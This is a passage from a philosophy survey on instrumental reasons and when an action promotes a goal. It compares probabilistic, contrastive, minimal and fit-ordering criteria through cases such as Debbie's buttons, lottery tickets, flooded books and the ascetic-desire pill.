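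Sharadin gives an example where the shorthand could mislead. A job applicant will get the job if he emails the department chair or the dean, but not if he emails the college president. A friend can tell him that emailing the dean promotes his getting the job. If he has just asked about the chair as well, the remark could be out of place, because emailing the dean is no better than emailing the chair.

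However, the cases that refuted Finlay's criterion are also a problem for the usual contrast. If "Debbie's pressing A promotes her goal" is short for "pressing A rather than not pressing A promotes it", the claim is false, because Debbie would otherwise have pressed B. Sharadin and Dellsén accept this in a note, saying that in her case not pressing A and pressing B are two descriptions of one course of action, so the result is no odder than the third line of the list above. That seems right, but the plain claim, which seemed obviously true, is still false on its usual reading. The same problem arises for Bertie's sporadic training, because not training sporadically would almost certainly mean training regularly.

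The plain claims are true only if the conversation supplies button C as the contrast in one case and no training in the other. It often will. Someone who says that a little training would help Bertie is presumably comparing it with no training at all. But this means that much of the account's success in matching our ordinary judgements depends on how conversations select contrasts, which Sharadin and Dellsén leave to others to explain.

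The relevant alternatives depend on what the speaker has in mind, not on the agent. Suppose Bertie's coach says that sporadic training won't promote his finishing, and his sister says that it will. If the coach is comparing it with regular training and the sister with no training, both are right. Bertie's reasons needn't depend on who is talking about him. Whatever either speaker has in mind, he has a reason to train sporadically rather than not at all, but no reason to train sporadically rather than regularly. The speaker affects only the meaning of sentences that leave the alternatives unstated. Snedegar also allows that some reasons, perhaps moral ones, may be relative to a special set of alternatives, such as everything open to the agent. The conversation wouldn't affect which alternatives matter for those reasons.

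Elson objects that the contrastive account doesn't strictly answer whether Debbie promotes her goal by pressing A, because it gives an answer only once someone names an alternative. He thinks she clearly does promote it, and he finds an appeal to context unsatisfying without a serious argument. A contrastivist can reply that the question was incomplete. According to a review in the *Philosophical Review* of Snedegar's book *Contrastive Reasons*, Snedegar takes this view of a similar question. A headache may be a reason to spend the evening reading rather than clubbing, but not reading rather than knitting. On his view, it is a mistake to ask whether the headache is a reason to read without naming an alternative.

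So the contrastive account does replace the original question. It ranks Debbie's options, with A and B tied above C, but doesn't divide them into those that promote her goal and those that don't. The ranking is all she needs in order to choose. Whether anything is lost depends on whether a satisfactory dividing line exists, and the main evidence that it doesn't is that every baseline so far has failed. Elson points out that a single successful baseline would undercut that evidence, and he believes he has found one.

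### Elson's minimal criterion

Elson separates whether an action promotes a goal from how strongly it does so, and he links each to reasons with its own principle. Suppose an agent has reason to bring about some outcome. The first principle is that she has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would promote that outcome. The second is that she has more reason to do one thing than another if and only if the former would promote the outcome to a greater degree.

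His account of degree uses the same inequality as the contrastive criterion:

φ-ing promotes G to a greater degree than ψ-ing if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

Elson thinks that when only one goal is relevant, this ranking determines what the agent has most and least reason to do. He regards using the ranking alone, without a baseline, as a last resort because it would revise our ordinary thinking too much. He wants to keep the idea that some actions promote a goal and others don't.

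Elson shows that an action can promote a goal even if its chance of success is below the mean for all the actions the agent can do, counting each as equally likely. Rhys can buy any number of raffle tickets from none to 500, so his mean chance of winning the bicycle is .5. Buying ten tickets gives him only a .02 chance, but it still promotes his winning. A test based on the mean would also depend on how finely we divide the options. Counting a poor option as several slightly different ones lowers the mean, so an unrelated option might then count as promoting the goal.

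Elson therefore puts the line just above the bottom. He calls the set of mutually exclusive actions that an agent can do at a given moment her ability set. It usually includes doing nothing. His minimal criterion is:

φ-ing promotes G if and only if there is some ψ in the agent's ability set such that pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

An action promotes the goal unless it ranks last or ties for last. Lin asked how likely Debbie was to press C, but on Elson's view we should ask whether she can press it. If she can, pressing A and pressing B each promote her goal, even if it was certain that she wouldn't press C. If C is in a locked glass case and she has to press A or B, she will succeed whatever she does, so nothing she does promotes her goal. Elson reads the original story as implying that she can press C, and DiPaolo has told him that he reads it the same way.

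The agent's present inclinations don't matter on this criterion, but other people's do. Black's readiness to step in affects how likely Julie is to succeed if she doesn't press her button, so it helps determine what she promotes.

Under Elson's criterion, an action promotes a goal if doing it rather than at least one other available action promotes the goal in the contrastive sense. The two accounts therefore agree about any pair of actions. They differ over claims that don't name an alternative. For Sharadin and Dellsén, the conversational context determines which alternative is relevant, whereas for Elson the claim is true if it holds relative to at least one available alternative.

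### Four things to do with $10,000

Elson's main example is a man who has $10,000 and wants to have $20,000 in ten years. He can invest the money, put it in a savings account, do nothing, give half of it to charity or give it all away. The savings account gives him a .3 chance of success. On Elson's definition, an action dispromotes a goal if the agent can do something else that would make success more likely.

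| Action | Chance of $20,000 | Promotes the goal rather than | Promotes the goal (Elson) | Dispromotes the goal (Elson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest all of it | .7 | doing nothing, giving half, giving all | yes | no |
| Do nothing | .1 | giving half, giving all | yes | yes |
| Give half away | .05 | giving all | yes | yes |
| Give all away | .01 | no other option | no | yes |

Both accounts rank investing first and giving everything away last, but they differ on a claim such as "giving half away promotes his goal". This claim would normally be false on the contrastive account, because most people would compare giving half away with keeping the money. It would be true in a conversation about a man choosing between giving half and giving all. On Elson's criterion, it is true in every conversation, even though giving half away makes the man only half as likely to reach his target as doing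 nothing.

The case also shows that contrastivists must choose how to measure degrees of promotion. Sharadin and Dellsén suggest measuring how far one action rather than another promotes a goal by the difference between the two chances, though they also mention the ratio. Investing rather than doing nothing adds .6 to the man's chance and multiplies it by 7. Doing nothing rather than giving everything away adds only .09 but multiplies it by 10. The first therefore promotes his goal more by difference but less by ratio. The two measures rank actions the same way when the alternative is the same, so the choice between them doesn't affect what he should do with his money. It matters only when comparing one contrast with another.

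### Are reasons too easy to come by?

Given promotionalism, Elson's criterion implies that wanting to double his money gives the man some reason to give half of it away. Elson recognizes that this sounds implausible, but he argues for it with a dilemma. He first supposes that there are reasons for actions but none against them. The man has no reason to give everything away, and less reason to do that than to give half away. So he must have some reason to give half away, or nothing would explain the difference.

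If there are also reasons against actions, one could say that the man has no reason to give either gift and a stronger reason against giving the larger one. Elson finds this view attractive but unsustainable, because a criterion that implies it, such as Schroeder's, runs into the problem of the sticky baseline. He softens this in his conclusion, where he grants that a defender of Schroeder could use reasons against other actions to explain why someone has most reason to do nothing, although she never has *a* reason to do nothing. He calls this an oddity, though perhaps an acceptable one, before rejecting Schroeder's baseline as an account of reasons. If the oddity is even close to acceptable, the second half of the dilemma is much weaker than the first.

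Elson also appeals to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something. A man who has given half his money away can at least say in mitigation that he didn't give it all away, and Elson thinks any such mitigation counts in favour of what he did. We overlook such reasons because much stronger ones outweigh them, and because mentioning them would mislead. To make this reason easier to see, Elson adds a second goal: the man also badly wants his name on his old college's list of donors, and a gift of either size will put it there. Now he clearly ought to give half rather than all, because that leaves him a better chance of doubling what he has.

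That verdict is hard to dispute, but it doesn't support Elson's criterion over its rivals. A contrastivist will say that giving half rather than all promotes the man's first goal, and someone who believes in reasons against actions will say that he has a stronger reason against giving it all. The man also mentions the alternative in his plea in mitigation, so the plea fits the contrastive reading at least as well.

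Snedegar considered a view much like Elson's and rejected it because it allows a single goal to make the same fact a reason both for and against the same action. For example, doing nothing gives the man a .1 chance of $20,000, which is better than giving his money away and worse than investing it. Elson answers with the example of someone looking for strong coffee, when there is weak coffee in the bathroom, fairly strong filter coffee in the study and very strong espresso in the kitchen. The filter coffee seems to be a reason to go to the study, given what is in the bathroom, and a reason not to go there, given what is in the kitchen. This is a good answer, but it attaches an alternative to each reason, and a contrastivist would describe the example in nearly the same way.

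Elson objects in turn that, on Snedegar's definition, only the best option in a set has a reason in its favour. If the set is everything Rhys can do, he has no reason to buy 499 of the 500 tickets, because he could buy all of them. Snedegar can reply that Rhys has a reason to buy 499 rather than none, but then the answer again depends on which set is chosen.

Elson's criterion has another problem because it uses the worst option as the baseline. If the charity refused gifts of more than $5,000, giving half away would become the man's worst option. It would then no longer promote his goal, although his chance of success after making the gift would still be .05. Elson objected to Lin's view on the grounds that reasons should not come and go with the agent's inclinations, but his own view makes them come and go with the agent's worst available option.

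And an agent can usually do something very bad for her goal. According to Sharadin, a man who wants to get wet has no instrumental reason to put up his umbrella. But if he might still get wet under it, and could instead go indoors where he would certainly stay dry, Elson's criterion implies that putting it up promotes his getting wet. It also implies that Brett has a reason, full stop, to cook and eat people whenever he could eat poison instead. Elson can add that Brett has far stronger reasons to eat something else. But on this criterion, knowing that an action promotes a goal tells us only that the agent could have done worse. We have to look at the ranking to learn anything more.

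## Ordering worlds by how well they fit the goal

Every criterion so far compares chances of success. In 2014 Sharadin proposed measuring instead how closely the world matches what the agent wants, largely because he thinks agents can promote goals they have no chance of achieving.

The idea comes from a familiar way of telling desires from beliefs, by their "direction of fit", which Sharadin traces to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. We adjust our beliefs to fit the world, but we try to adjust the world to fit our desires. If a man believes there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, he should change his mind. If he wants milk in the fridge and there isn't any, nothing is wrong with his desire, and he should buy some milk. Philosophers disagree about how to spell out this metaphor and whether it solves any serious problem. Sharadin sets those disputes aside because he needs only the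 idea that some worlds fit a desire better than others.

A belief is either true or false, but a world can fit a goal to a greater or lesser degree. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of Sia, who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach. A world where she has counted 99% of the grains fits her goal better than one where she has counted 50%, although she hasn't achieved the goal in either. Ranking all possible worlds in this way gives the fit ordering for her goal. If w₁ ≻ w₂ means that world w₁ fits the goal strictly better than world w₂, the fit criterion is:

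φ-ing promotes G if and only if wφ ≻ w@.

Here wφ is the world where the agent does φ, and w@ is the comparison world, which Sharadin defines as the actual world before she acts. Each time Sia counts another grain, the world fits her goal a little better than it did, so she promotes her goal even if she has no prospect of finishing the count.

### What the ordering leaves open

The ordering contains no numbers, so the criterion can't measure how much an action promotes a goal. Counting one grain and counting half the beach both promote Sia's goal, but we can't say that one promotes it more.

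The ordering may also fail to rank some of the worlds she could bring about. Suppose she could count 60% of the grains with many mistakes, or 50% with none. If the two worlds fit her goal equally well, counting one more grain in the first would make it better than the second. But it's hard to believe that a single grain would make that difference, which suggests that the worlds are incomparable. An action that takes her from one such world to the other neither promotes her goal nor sets it back.

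In other cases there is an ordering but the agent doesn't know what it is. Sharadin wants a cup of coffee, and asks whether a world where he gets instant coffee fits his desire as well as one where he gets coffee from locally roasted beans. The answer depends on whether his desire distinguishes between them, and he may find that out only when somebody serves him instant coffee. He accepts that we don't always know which actions promote our desires, because we don't always know what we want.

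The source of the degrees of fit is less clear. If Julie needs her six bars of chocolate for a recipe and can't use fewer, it's hard to see how having four rather than three brings the world any closer to what she wants. DiPaolo and Behrends raise a related doubt in a note that extends their objection about nearby desires to this example. The fourth bar may promote only a desire for more chocolate, not the desire for six.

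They also point out that Sharadin explains the notion only with quantities, and they expect it to be harder to apply elsewhere. Suppose a woman wants her brother to forgive her for missing his wedding. Many people would say that a world where he has started answering her letters fits that goal better than one where he hasn't. But there is nothing to count, and someone who thinks he has either forgiven her or not could reasonably disagree.

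One way to handle the recipe, which Sharadin and Dellsén find attractive, is to let fit vary from person to person. Two people might both want 100 bars of chocolate and both have 49, yet the world might fit one person's desire better because the other cares a great deal about getting the last 51. A cook who needs six bars and a child who wants six could then have different orderings. But fit would depend on more than the content of the goal, so knowing only that Julie wants six bars wouldn't be enough to work out the ordering. Sharadin and Dellsén don't insist on this view, and they also describe how their argument would go if fit were the same for everyone with the same desire in the same situation.

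In a note to his later paper, Sharadin says that we needn't settle on a single account of similarity or fit. He compares this to how semantics uses similarity between worlds, citing the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's view, "if you had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in the worlds most like ours in which you drop it. We can use that test with only a rough idea of what makes worlds similar. A rough idea is also enough for Sia's case, since 99% of the grains is clearly closer to all of them than 50% is.

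It isn't enough for some of Sharadin's other examples. In the 2014 paper, he says that filling his car's empty tank brings the world no closer to fitting his desire to be at the State Fair. He also describes an activist who calls for stricter pollution controls before an audience so hostile that she makes environmental responsibility less likely. Sharadin thinks she still promotes environmental responsibility, because a world where more people call for it is "more like the world where her cause is already won". But a world where his tank is full is also more like the world where he is at the Fair, since he can get there only by car. If any such resemblance counts as fit, the full tank should count too.

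He could answer that calling for environmental responsibility is part of being environmentally responsible, whereas having petrol is not part of attending a fair. This reasonable distinction suggests that only what the goal is about should count towards fit. But it requires a fairly definite account of fit and of which facts belong to a goal's content.

### Before and after, or with and without

The fit criterion also depends on the choice of comparison world. In both papers, Sharadin defines w@ as the actual world prior to the action, so the criterion compares how things are before the agent acts with how they are as a result. But when he applies the criterion in the later paper, he asks whether worlds where the agent acts fit her goals better than "worlds where the agent doesn't so act". The 2014 paper contains a similar slip. Julie has five bars and can give up four of them for a small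 chance of winning five more, and Sharadin says that she will very likely be worse off "than she was had she not taken the bet", which conflates how things were with how they would have been. The two are the same in this example, because Julie would have kept her five bars if she had turned down the bet.

Sharadin and Dellsén compare worlds with and without the action when they restate the idea in contrastive form:

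φ-ing rather than ψ-ing promotes G if wφ ≻ wψ.

Here wφ is the closest possible world where the agent does φ, the one that would come about if she did it, and wψ is the closest world where she does ψ. This version uses two kinds of similarity. Closeness to the actual world determines which two worlds we compare, and fit with the goal determines which is better. Sharadin and Dellsén write "if" rather than "if and only if" because they think an action can also promote a goal without improving fit.

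The two comparisons give different results whenever things would have changed without the agent. Suppose a woman keeps 100 books in her cellar and wants them all dry. One night the cellar floods. When she starts carrying the books upstairs, 90 are still dry, and when she finishes, 60 are. If she had stayed in bed, only 20 would have been dry by then. She has saved 40 books, but the world fits her goal less well than before she started.

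Now suppose the flood is over, and 20 of a man's 100 books are dry while the rest lie open in a warm room. He packs them all into boxes, and by evening 50 are dry. If he had left them alone, 80 would have been dry. The world fits his goal of having dry books better than it did before, even though his packing kept 30 books from drying.

| Action | Dry before | Dry after the action | Dry without the action | Before and after | With and without |
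|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the books upstairs | 90 | 60 | 20 | sets the goal back | promotes the goal |
| Packing the books into boxes | 20 | 50 | 80 | promotes the goal | sets the goal back |

Comparing what happens with and without the action is clearly right in both cases. Using the other comparison, we would blame the woman for the flood and credit the man with the warmth of the room.

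Sharadin's 2014 wording helps avoid the second result. He calls wφ the "causal upshot" of the action, and says that fit must increase "as a causal result" of it. The number of dry books goes up by 30, but not because the man put them in boxes, so on this wording he doesn't promote his goal. The wording doesn't solve the woman's case, though, because she prevented a larger fall and there was no increase for her to cause. And to explain why the boxes didn't cause the other 30 books to dry, we would probably have to consider what would have happened without the boxes.

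Goals of keeping things as they are cause the same trouble even when nothing gets worse. The man with the umbrella wants to stay dry, and he is dry both before and after he puts it up. Fit doesn't increase, so on a before-and-after comparison he doesn't promote his goal. Yet Sharadin introduces promotion with this example in the later paper. Similarly, if all 100 books are already dry, putting sandbags at the cellar door couldn't promote the goal of keeping them dry on this comparison. Comparing worlds with and without the action gives the right answer if the rain would have soaked the man or the water would have reached the books.

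Philosophers who use probabilities face the same choice. Lin's *Simple Probabilistic Promotion* compares the chance of success before and after the action, while the minimal criterion in *Probabilistic promotion and ability* compares an action with its alternatives. But the flood is less of a problem for Lin than for Sharadin. The chance of success before the action is a forecast, so it already takes the rising water into account, whereas how well the world fits the woman's goal at that moment depends only on which books are dry. If she was unlikely to get out of bed, the chance that half her books would survive the night was low, and she raised it by carrying them upstairs.

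Measuring by fit also has the advantage of not relying on a forecast. Sporadic training was a problem for Lin because Bertie's conscientiousness made it likely from the outset that he would finish his marathon. But however conscientious he is, he hasn't run any of it at the outset. His fit with the goal therefore starts at zero, and sporadic training can't lower it.

Sharadin argues that the fit criterion passes the test of guaranteed success because Debbie lacks what she wants before she presses button A and has it afterwards. This argument no longer works if the criterion instead compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. If Debbie hadn't pressed A, she would have pressed B, and the resulting world would have fitted her goal just as well. This contrastive version therefore gives the same verdicts about Debbie and Julie as the contrastive probabilistic criterion, so appealing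 to fit has no advantage in such cases.

Even the original version passes the test only when the agent doesn't yet have what she wants. Sharadin assumes this about Debbie but leaves it out of his formal conditions. The woman who wants 7 to be a prime number meets those conditions when she scratches her left ear. The world fits her goal perfectly both before and after, so on the fit criterion scratching her ear doesn't promote it. That answer is sensible, but it conflicts with Sharadin's constraint as he states it.

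### Moments and histories

The phrase "the actual world before the action" is also unclear. Philosophers usually take a possible world to include the whole of history, past and future. On that view, the actual world before Sia counts a grain is the same world as the actual world after she counts it. Then wφ and w@ are the same world, neither fits her goal better than the other, and no actual action ever promotes anything. A comparison of before and after therefore needs momentary states of the world, while a comparison with and without the action can use either momentary states or whole histories.

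The choice makes a large difference to actions that only prepare for something else. Suppose Sia buys a machine that counts sand and uses it for the rest of her life. On the momentary reading, buying the machine doesn't promote her goal, because when she pays for it she hasn't counted any more grains and the world fits her goal no better than before. On the whole-history reading it does, because the history in which she buys the machine contains far more counting than the one in which she doesn't.

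Sharadin argues that an increase in fit can't be the only way to promote a goal, because filling the petrol tank promotes the agent's goal without adding fit. This argument works only if worlds are momentary. While the agent is standing at the pump, the world fits his goal no better than before. But if we compare whole histories, the one in which he fills the tank contains a trip to the Fair, and the other contains an afternoon at home. Filling the tank then promotes his goal by increasing fit, without appeal to probability.

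The momentary reading also needs a rule for which moment to look at. The full tank adds no fit while he is at the petrol station, but the fit is perfect by the afternoon, when he is at the Fair. The moment just after the action works for Sia's next grain of sand but not for the books, because the woman can't see what she has achieved until the water stops rising. If we always looked at that moment, almost no preparation would promote anything. We could instead look at the time the goal is about, such as the day of the Fair. This would give much the same results as comparing histories, but Sia's goal doesn't mention a time.

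In the later paper, Sharadin allows that if an agent had to acquire vast resources as a "necessary means" to her goal, a world where she did so would fit the goal better. But petrol was a necessary means of getting to the Fair, so filling the tank should also have improved the fit. One could reconcile the two remarks by saying that the means is sometimes part of what the agent wants, as when someone wants to reach a summit on foot. In that case, though, walking improves the fit because she wants to walk, not because it is necessary.

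Comparing whole histories still leaves a problem about preparation, because a preparation then counts as promoting a goal only if it ends up helping. Suppose Sharadin puts a spare tyre in the boot and drives to the Fair without a puncture. The tyre made him more likely to arrive, but he would have arrived without it, so the history with the tyre fits his goal no better than the one without it. Similarly, if a thief takes the car an hour after he fills the tank, filling it didn't promote his going to the Fair on this view.

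Some people will accept these results and say that the tyre would have promoted his goal if he had needed it, but as things turned out it didn't. Yet he still seems to have had a reason to pack the tyre, and under promotionalism he had an instrumental reason to do so only if it promoted one of his goals. He could have another goal, such as peace of mind on the road, but it would be odd if he needed one to have a reason to carry a spare.

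### Lottery tickets and ties

Sharadin and Dellsén use the lottery to show that better fit can't be necessary for promotion. Suppose the woman who wants $100 has only a dollar, a ticket costs a dollar, and in the closest world where she buys one, she loses. She then has nothing, whereas she would still have a dollar if she didn't buy the ticket. A dollar is closer to $100 than nothing is, so buying the ticket makes the world fit her goal less well. If promotion required an increase in fit, buying the ticket would set her goal back, even though it raises her chance of getting the money.

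The fit criterion fails even if having a dollar is no closer to what she wants than having nothing, just as having a fourth bar of chocolate might be no help with a recipe that needs six. In that case, a losing ticket leaves the fit unchanged, so by that criterion buying it still doesn't promote her goal. Choosing a different comparison world doesn't help either. Just after she buys the ticket, she has a dollar less than she had before, and if it loses, she also has a dollar less than she would have had without it.

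The criterion's result is more plausible if the ticket wins, because the resulting world then fits her goal perfectly. But suppose two people with the same goal buy tickets for the same draw, with the same chance of winning, and only one wins. The criterion then implies that only the winner promoted his goal. That may be acceptable as an account of who got closer to $100, but it is wrong as an account of who had a reason to buy a ticket, since both were in the same situation when they bought them.

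The closest world where she buys a ticket may not be one where she loses. Each of the 100 tickets is equally likely to come up. A world where her ticket wins seems no further from the actual one than a world where ticket 17 wins, so there are 100 equally close worlds, and she wins in one of them. In another example, Sharadin and Dellsén give a woman 49 of the 100 tickets to block the reply that she wins in the closest world where she keeps them. They seem to assume that the more likely result is also the closer one. There are more ways for her to lose than to win, but none of the 51 losing worlds is closer than any of the 49 winning ones.

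They suggest in a note that if there is no single closest world, as there may not be, we would have to compare the average fit of all the closest worlds where the agent does each thing. They don't pursue the problem, since it doesn't affect their objections or arise for the account they go on to propose. But it does affect the criterion, because an average requires numbers and the fit ordering doesn't contain any.

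Suppose the woman with the flooded cellar can carry her books upstairs in the dark or ring a neighbour. If she carries them, 70 will be dry in the morning if she keeps her footing and 30 if she slips, and the two worlds are equally close. If she rings the neighbour, exactly 50 will be dry. We could measure fit by the proportion of her books that are dry, by the square of that proportion, or by its square root. All three measures put the outcomes in the same order, with 70 dry books above 50 and 50 above 30, but they disagree about the averages:

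- With the proportion itself, carrying averages (.7 + .3) ÷ 2 = .5, and ringing also gives .5.
- With the square, carrying averages (.49 + .09) ÷ 2 = .29, and ringing gives .25.
- With the square root, carrying averages about .69, and ringing gives about .71.

So carrying the books rather than ringing the neighbour leaves the average fit unchanged on the first measure, raises it on the second and lowers it on the third. All three measures order the worlds the same way, so we can't use the ordering to decide which answer is correct.

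We could deal with ties without using numbers by saying that carrying the books rather than ringing promotes her goal only if every tied world where she carries them fits the goal better than the world where she rings. This rule is very strict. Carrying fails it because she might slip, and would fail even if she saved all her books in 99 tied worlds and slipped in only one. Likewise, buying a lottery ticket would pass only if every ticket won.

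We could instead require only that at least one of the tied worlds fits better. Carrying rather than ringing then promotes her goal, because 70 dry books are better than 50. But if the rule also counts an action as promoting the goal when it does better than one of several tied alternatives, ringing rather than carrying promotes it too, because 50 are better than 30. Neither rule helps her decide what to do. To decide, she would need to know how likely she is to slip and how much better 70 dry books would be than 50.

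## Goals that can be approached but never achieved

If an agent has no chance of achieving a goal whatever she does, no probabilistic criterion counts anything she does as promoting it. Sharadin thinks that agents can promote such goals all the same, and concludes that promotion can't always be a rise in probability. In the clearest version of his argument, a woman wants none of her desires ever to be satisfied. Call her Agatha, the name DiPaolo and Behrends gave to the agent in an earlier version, and call this her ascetic desire. Sharadin and Dellsén imagine someone with this desire choosing between a pill that will frustrate a large share of her desires and a placebo. The argument has five steps:

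1. Whatever Agatha does, the probability that her ascetic desire is satisfied is 0.
2. She has a reason to take the pill rather than the placebo.
3. Given promotionalism, taking the pill therefore promotes one of her desires.
4. The desire it promotes is the ascetic one.
5. So an action can promote a desire without making its satisfaction more probable.

### Why the probability is zero

Agatha's ascetic desire is that none of her desires be satisfied. If it were satisfied, at least one of her desires would be satisfied, so the ascetic desire would not be satisfied after all. This is a contradiction, so the desire is unsatisfied in every possible world where she has it.

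This proof works only because the desire applies to itself. If Agatha wanted none of her *other* desires to be satisfied, she might succeed, and a pill that frustrated many of them could make that more likely.

Taking the pill doesn't promote Agatha's ascetic desire on the contrastive criterion or on Lin's, because pr(G | pill) and pr(G | placebo) are both 0. It doesn't promote the desire on the minimal criterion in *Probabilistic promotion and ability* either, since no alternative can have a chance lower than 0. Coates's intrinsic likelihood doesn't help, because the desire's content makes it impossible to satisfy. But the pill can improve fit. If 30 of Agatha's desires would be satisfied with the placebo and only 10 with the pill, the pill brings about a world closer to the one she wants.

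Sharadin's two earlier examples are less secure. One was the desire to have no desires. An agent with 511 desires might cut them to 499 through Buddhist training, and Sharadin thinks this would promote her desire to have none. That desire is supposed to be impossible to satisfy because if she had no desires, she wouldn't have this one either, but this reasoning assumes that a desire must still exist when it is satisfied. A man who wants his ashes scattered at sea seems to get what he wants when his family scatters them, though he is no longer there to want it. Sharadin switched to the ascetic desire in 2016 to avoid this complication.

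In the other example, a woman wants to live forever and can take a pill that would give her another thousand years. Sharadin argues that no state of affairs could satisfy this desire, since being alive on one day never guarantees being alive the next. But endless life isn't contradictory, and DiPaolo and Behrends point out that Coates gives an intrinsic probability above 0 to anything that happens in some possible world. If living forever has any chance, the pill might raise it, because anyone who lives forever has to live through the next thousand years.

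### A reason doesn't identify the desire

DiPaolo and Behrends grant that the probability is 0 but object to Sharadin's inference from her having a reason to the claim that the action promotes a particular desire. Given promotionalism, her reason entails that the action promotes *some* desire of hers, but not that it promotes the desire in question. Sharadin can still defend the step from 3 to 4 as an inference to the best explanation, and he confirmed to them that he was inferring the promotion from the reason.

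They think a related desire explains the reason better. Agatha knows that she has many desires and that she can't have none without having fewer, so she probably wants to have fewer. The Buddhist training would satisfy that desire, which is enough to explain why she has a reason to undergo it. Similarly, someone with the ascetic desire probably also wants fewer of her desires to be satisfied, and the pill can certainly bring that about.

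To support this explanation, DiPaolo and Behrends remove the neighbouring desire from the example. If Agatha's only relevant desire is to have no desires at all, they no longer find it obvious that she has a reason to undergo the training. They also imagine that she wants to have many desires if she must have any. The training then moves her away from her second choice, so she has a reason against it, and again it is not obvious that she has any reason for it.

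As further evidence, Sharadin said that without the desire to live forever, the woman might have no reason to take the life-extending pill, and that if she wanted to live for only another 500 years, she might have a reason not to. DiPaolo and Behrends reply that a desire to live another thousand years would explain these judgements just as well. If she kept that desire after losing the desire to live forever, she would still have a reason to take the pill.

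They conclude with a rule they call "Check the Neighborhood". Before inferring that an action promotes a particular desire, we should look for neighbouring desires that would explain the agent's reason to act equally well. If we find one, we should not make the inference. Under this rule, Agatha's having a reason to take the pill is weak evidence that she can promote her ascetic desire, though the rule doesn't prove that she can't.

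The objection also threatens the fit criterion. If the training doesn't promote the desire to have no desires, but does make the world fit that desire better, then better fit isn't sufficient for promotion. Sharadin could deny that the training improves fit, but DiPaolo and Behrends say this would remove the motivation for his account.

### Explaining the neighbouring desire

Sharadin accepted the rule in 2016 and applied his argument to the desire behind Agatha's action instead of the action itself. Suppose Agatha takes the pill because she wants fewer of her desires to be satisfied. Sharadin argues that she has a reason to have this neighbouring desire. Under promotionalism, this means that having it promotes some desire of hers, and the obvious candidate is the ascetic desire. But nothing can make the ascetic desire more likely to be satisfied, so having the neighbouring desire must promote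 it in some other way.

This reply needs two assumptions, both of which Sharadin and Dellsén later called contentious. The first is that Agatha has a reason to have the neighbouring desire. A Humean may think that people need no reason for many of their desires. Nobody in the debate asks for Agatha's reason to have the ascetic desire, so it isn't clear why she must have one for its neighbour.

Sharadin finds it incredible that the two desires could be unrelated, and he claims that DiPaolo and Behrends already accept a rational connection between them. He cites one of their conditions for counting as a neighbour, but he reverses it. He says that a rational agent has the neighbouring desire, or a reason for it, only if she has the original one, whereas they say that a rational agent has the original desire only if she has the neighbouring one. They also list several other conditions, any of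 which is sufficient. One is that a person with the original desire probably has the neighbouring one too, which could be a fact about her psychology.

Their description of Agatha supports him better. They say she wants fewer desires because she knows she must have fewer to have none, and that sounds like a reason. A defender of probabilistic criteria could call this a natural mistake. Having fewer desires would be a step towards having none if she could have none, but she can't, so it isn't a means to anything.

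Sharadin describes a case in which the connection doesn't hold. A demon will kill you if any of your desires is satisfied, but the more are satisfied, the less painful your death will be. You have good reason to want none of your desires satisfied, but if you can't manage that, you should want as many satisfied as possible. He says the two desires don't seem rationally related here. But a world where fewer of your desires are satisfied is still closer, in number, to one where none are. If that always counts as better fit, frustrating a few of your desires promotes your ascetic desire even here, though it only makes your death more painful.

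Sharadin's second assumption is that reasons for having a desire work the same way as reasons for acting. One could reply that the ascetic desire makes it fitting to want fewer desires satisfied, without this second desire promoting anything. Sharadin sympathizes with this reply and has argued elsewhere that not all reasons depend on promotion. But his opponents in this exchange assume that all reasons do, so he thinks they can't use the reply without revising their objection.

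Even with both assumptions, having the neighbouring desire may not promote the ascetic one. Wanting fewer desires to be satisfied is itself a desire, so satisfying it adds one to Agatha's total of satisfied desires. If she would have taken the pill anyway, the neighbouring desire leaves her with one more satisfied desire, and the world fits her ascetic desire less well. The neighbouring desire helps only if it leads her to frustrate at least two desires that would otherwise have been satisfied.

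DiPaolo and Behrends could apply their rule again and look for a third desire that explains the second. Sharadin considers one candidate, the desire to have at most three desires satisfied. He sees no motive for looking further when the ascetic desire is already a good explanation, and he doubts that we could compare the two. If the third desire is the explanation, Agatha's reason to want fewer disappears once she has only two desires. If the ascetic desire is the explanation, the reason remains. To choose between them, we would have to know whether the reason remains, which is very close to knowing which desire explains it. He presents this as a difficulty for his opponents, but under their rule we can't make the inference whenever another explanation is equally good, so if we can't tell which is better, we have little basis for making it. Still, a third desire would itself need explaining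 if the second one did.

### Removing the neighbour

Lin agrees that Agatha has a reason to take the pill in the ordinary case, but he too attributes it to a neighbouring desire. He then supposes that the ascetic desire is the only one the pill might promote, and that taking it would be mildly unpleasant, which gives her a reason not to. In a passage Sharadin and Dellsén quote, he judges that "however weak this reason is", she has more reason against taking the pill than for it. He thinks this can only be because she has no reason of any weight to take it, and concludes that taking it doesn't promote her ascetic desire.

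The pill's unpleasantness is an awkward choice of drawback. Under promotionalism, the unpleasantness gives Agatha a reason against taking the pill only if she wants to avoid it. But if she does, taking the pill frustrates that desire too, which makes the world fit her ascetic desire even better. A defender of fit can therefore say that the unpleasantness counts both for and against taking the pill.

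Fischer's principle that reasons require a difference to the satisfaction of a desire supports Lin only if satisfaction is all or nothing, which is part of what the two sides dispute. If it is, the pill makes no difference, because Agatha's ascetic desire goes unsatisfied with or without it. Someone who believes in degrees of fit will answer that the pill does make a difference, because it brings the world closer to what she wants. Fischer also developed the principle for a different case, desires that are certain to be satisfied.

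Sharadin and Dellsén make three replies to Lin. First, they don't share his intuition. They think the ascetic desire could outweigh the reason against taking the pill if that reason is weak enough, and they point out that Lin offers no further argument.

Their second reply adds another pill. The weaker pill will frustrate a certain set of the agent's desires, and the stronger pill will frustrate the same set and one more. On Lin's view, she has no reason to take either pill, and so no more reason to take one than the other. Sharadin and Dellsén find this "bewildering", because they think she has a stronger reason to take the stronger pill, which promotes the ascetic desire better. The two-pill case improves on the original because readers need to judge only which pill she has more reason to take, not whether a very weak reason outweighs a slight discomfort. But it still relies on intuition,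 and Sharadin and Dellsén say in a note that readers are free to disagree with theirs.

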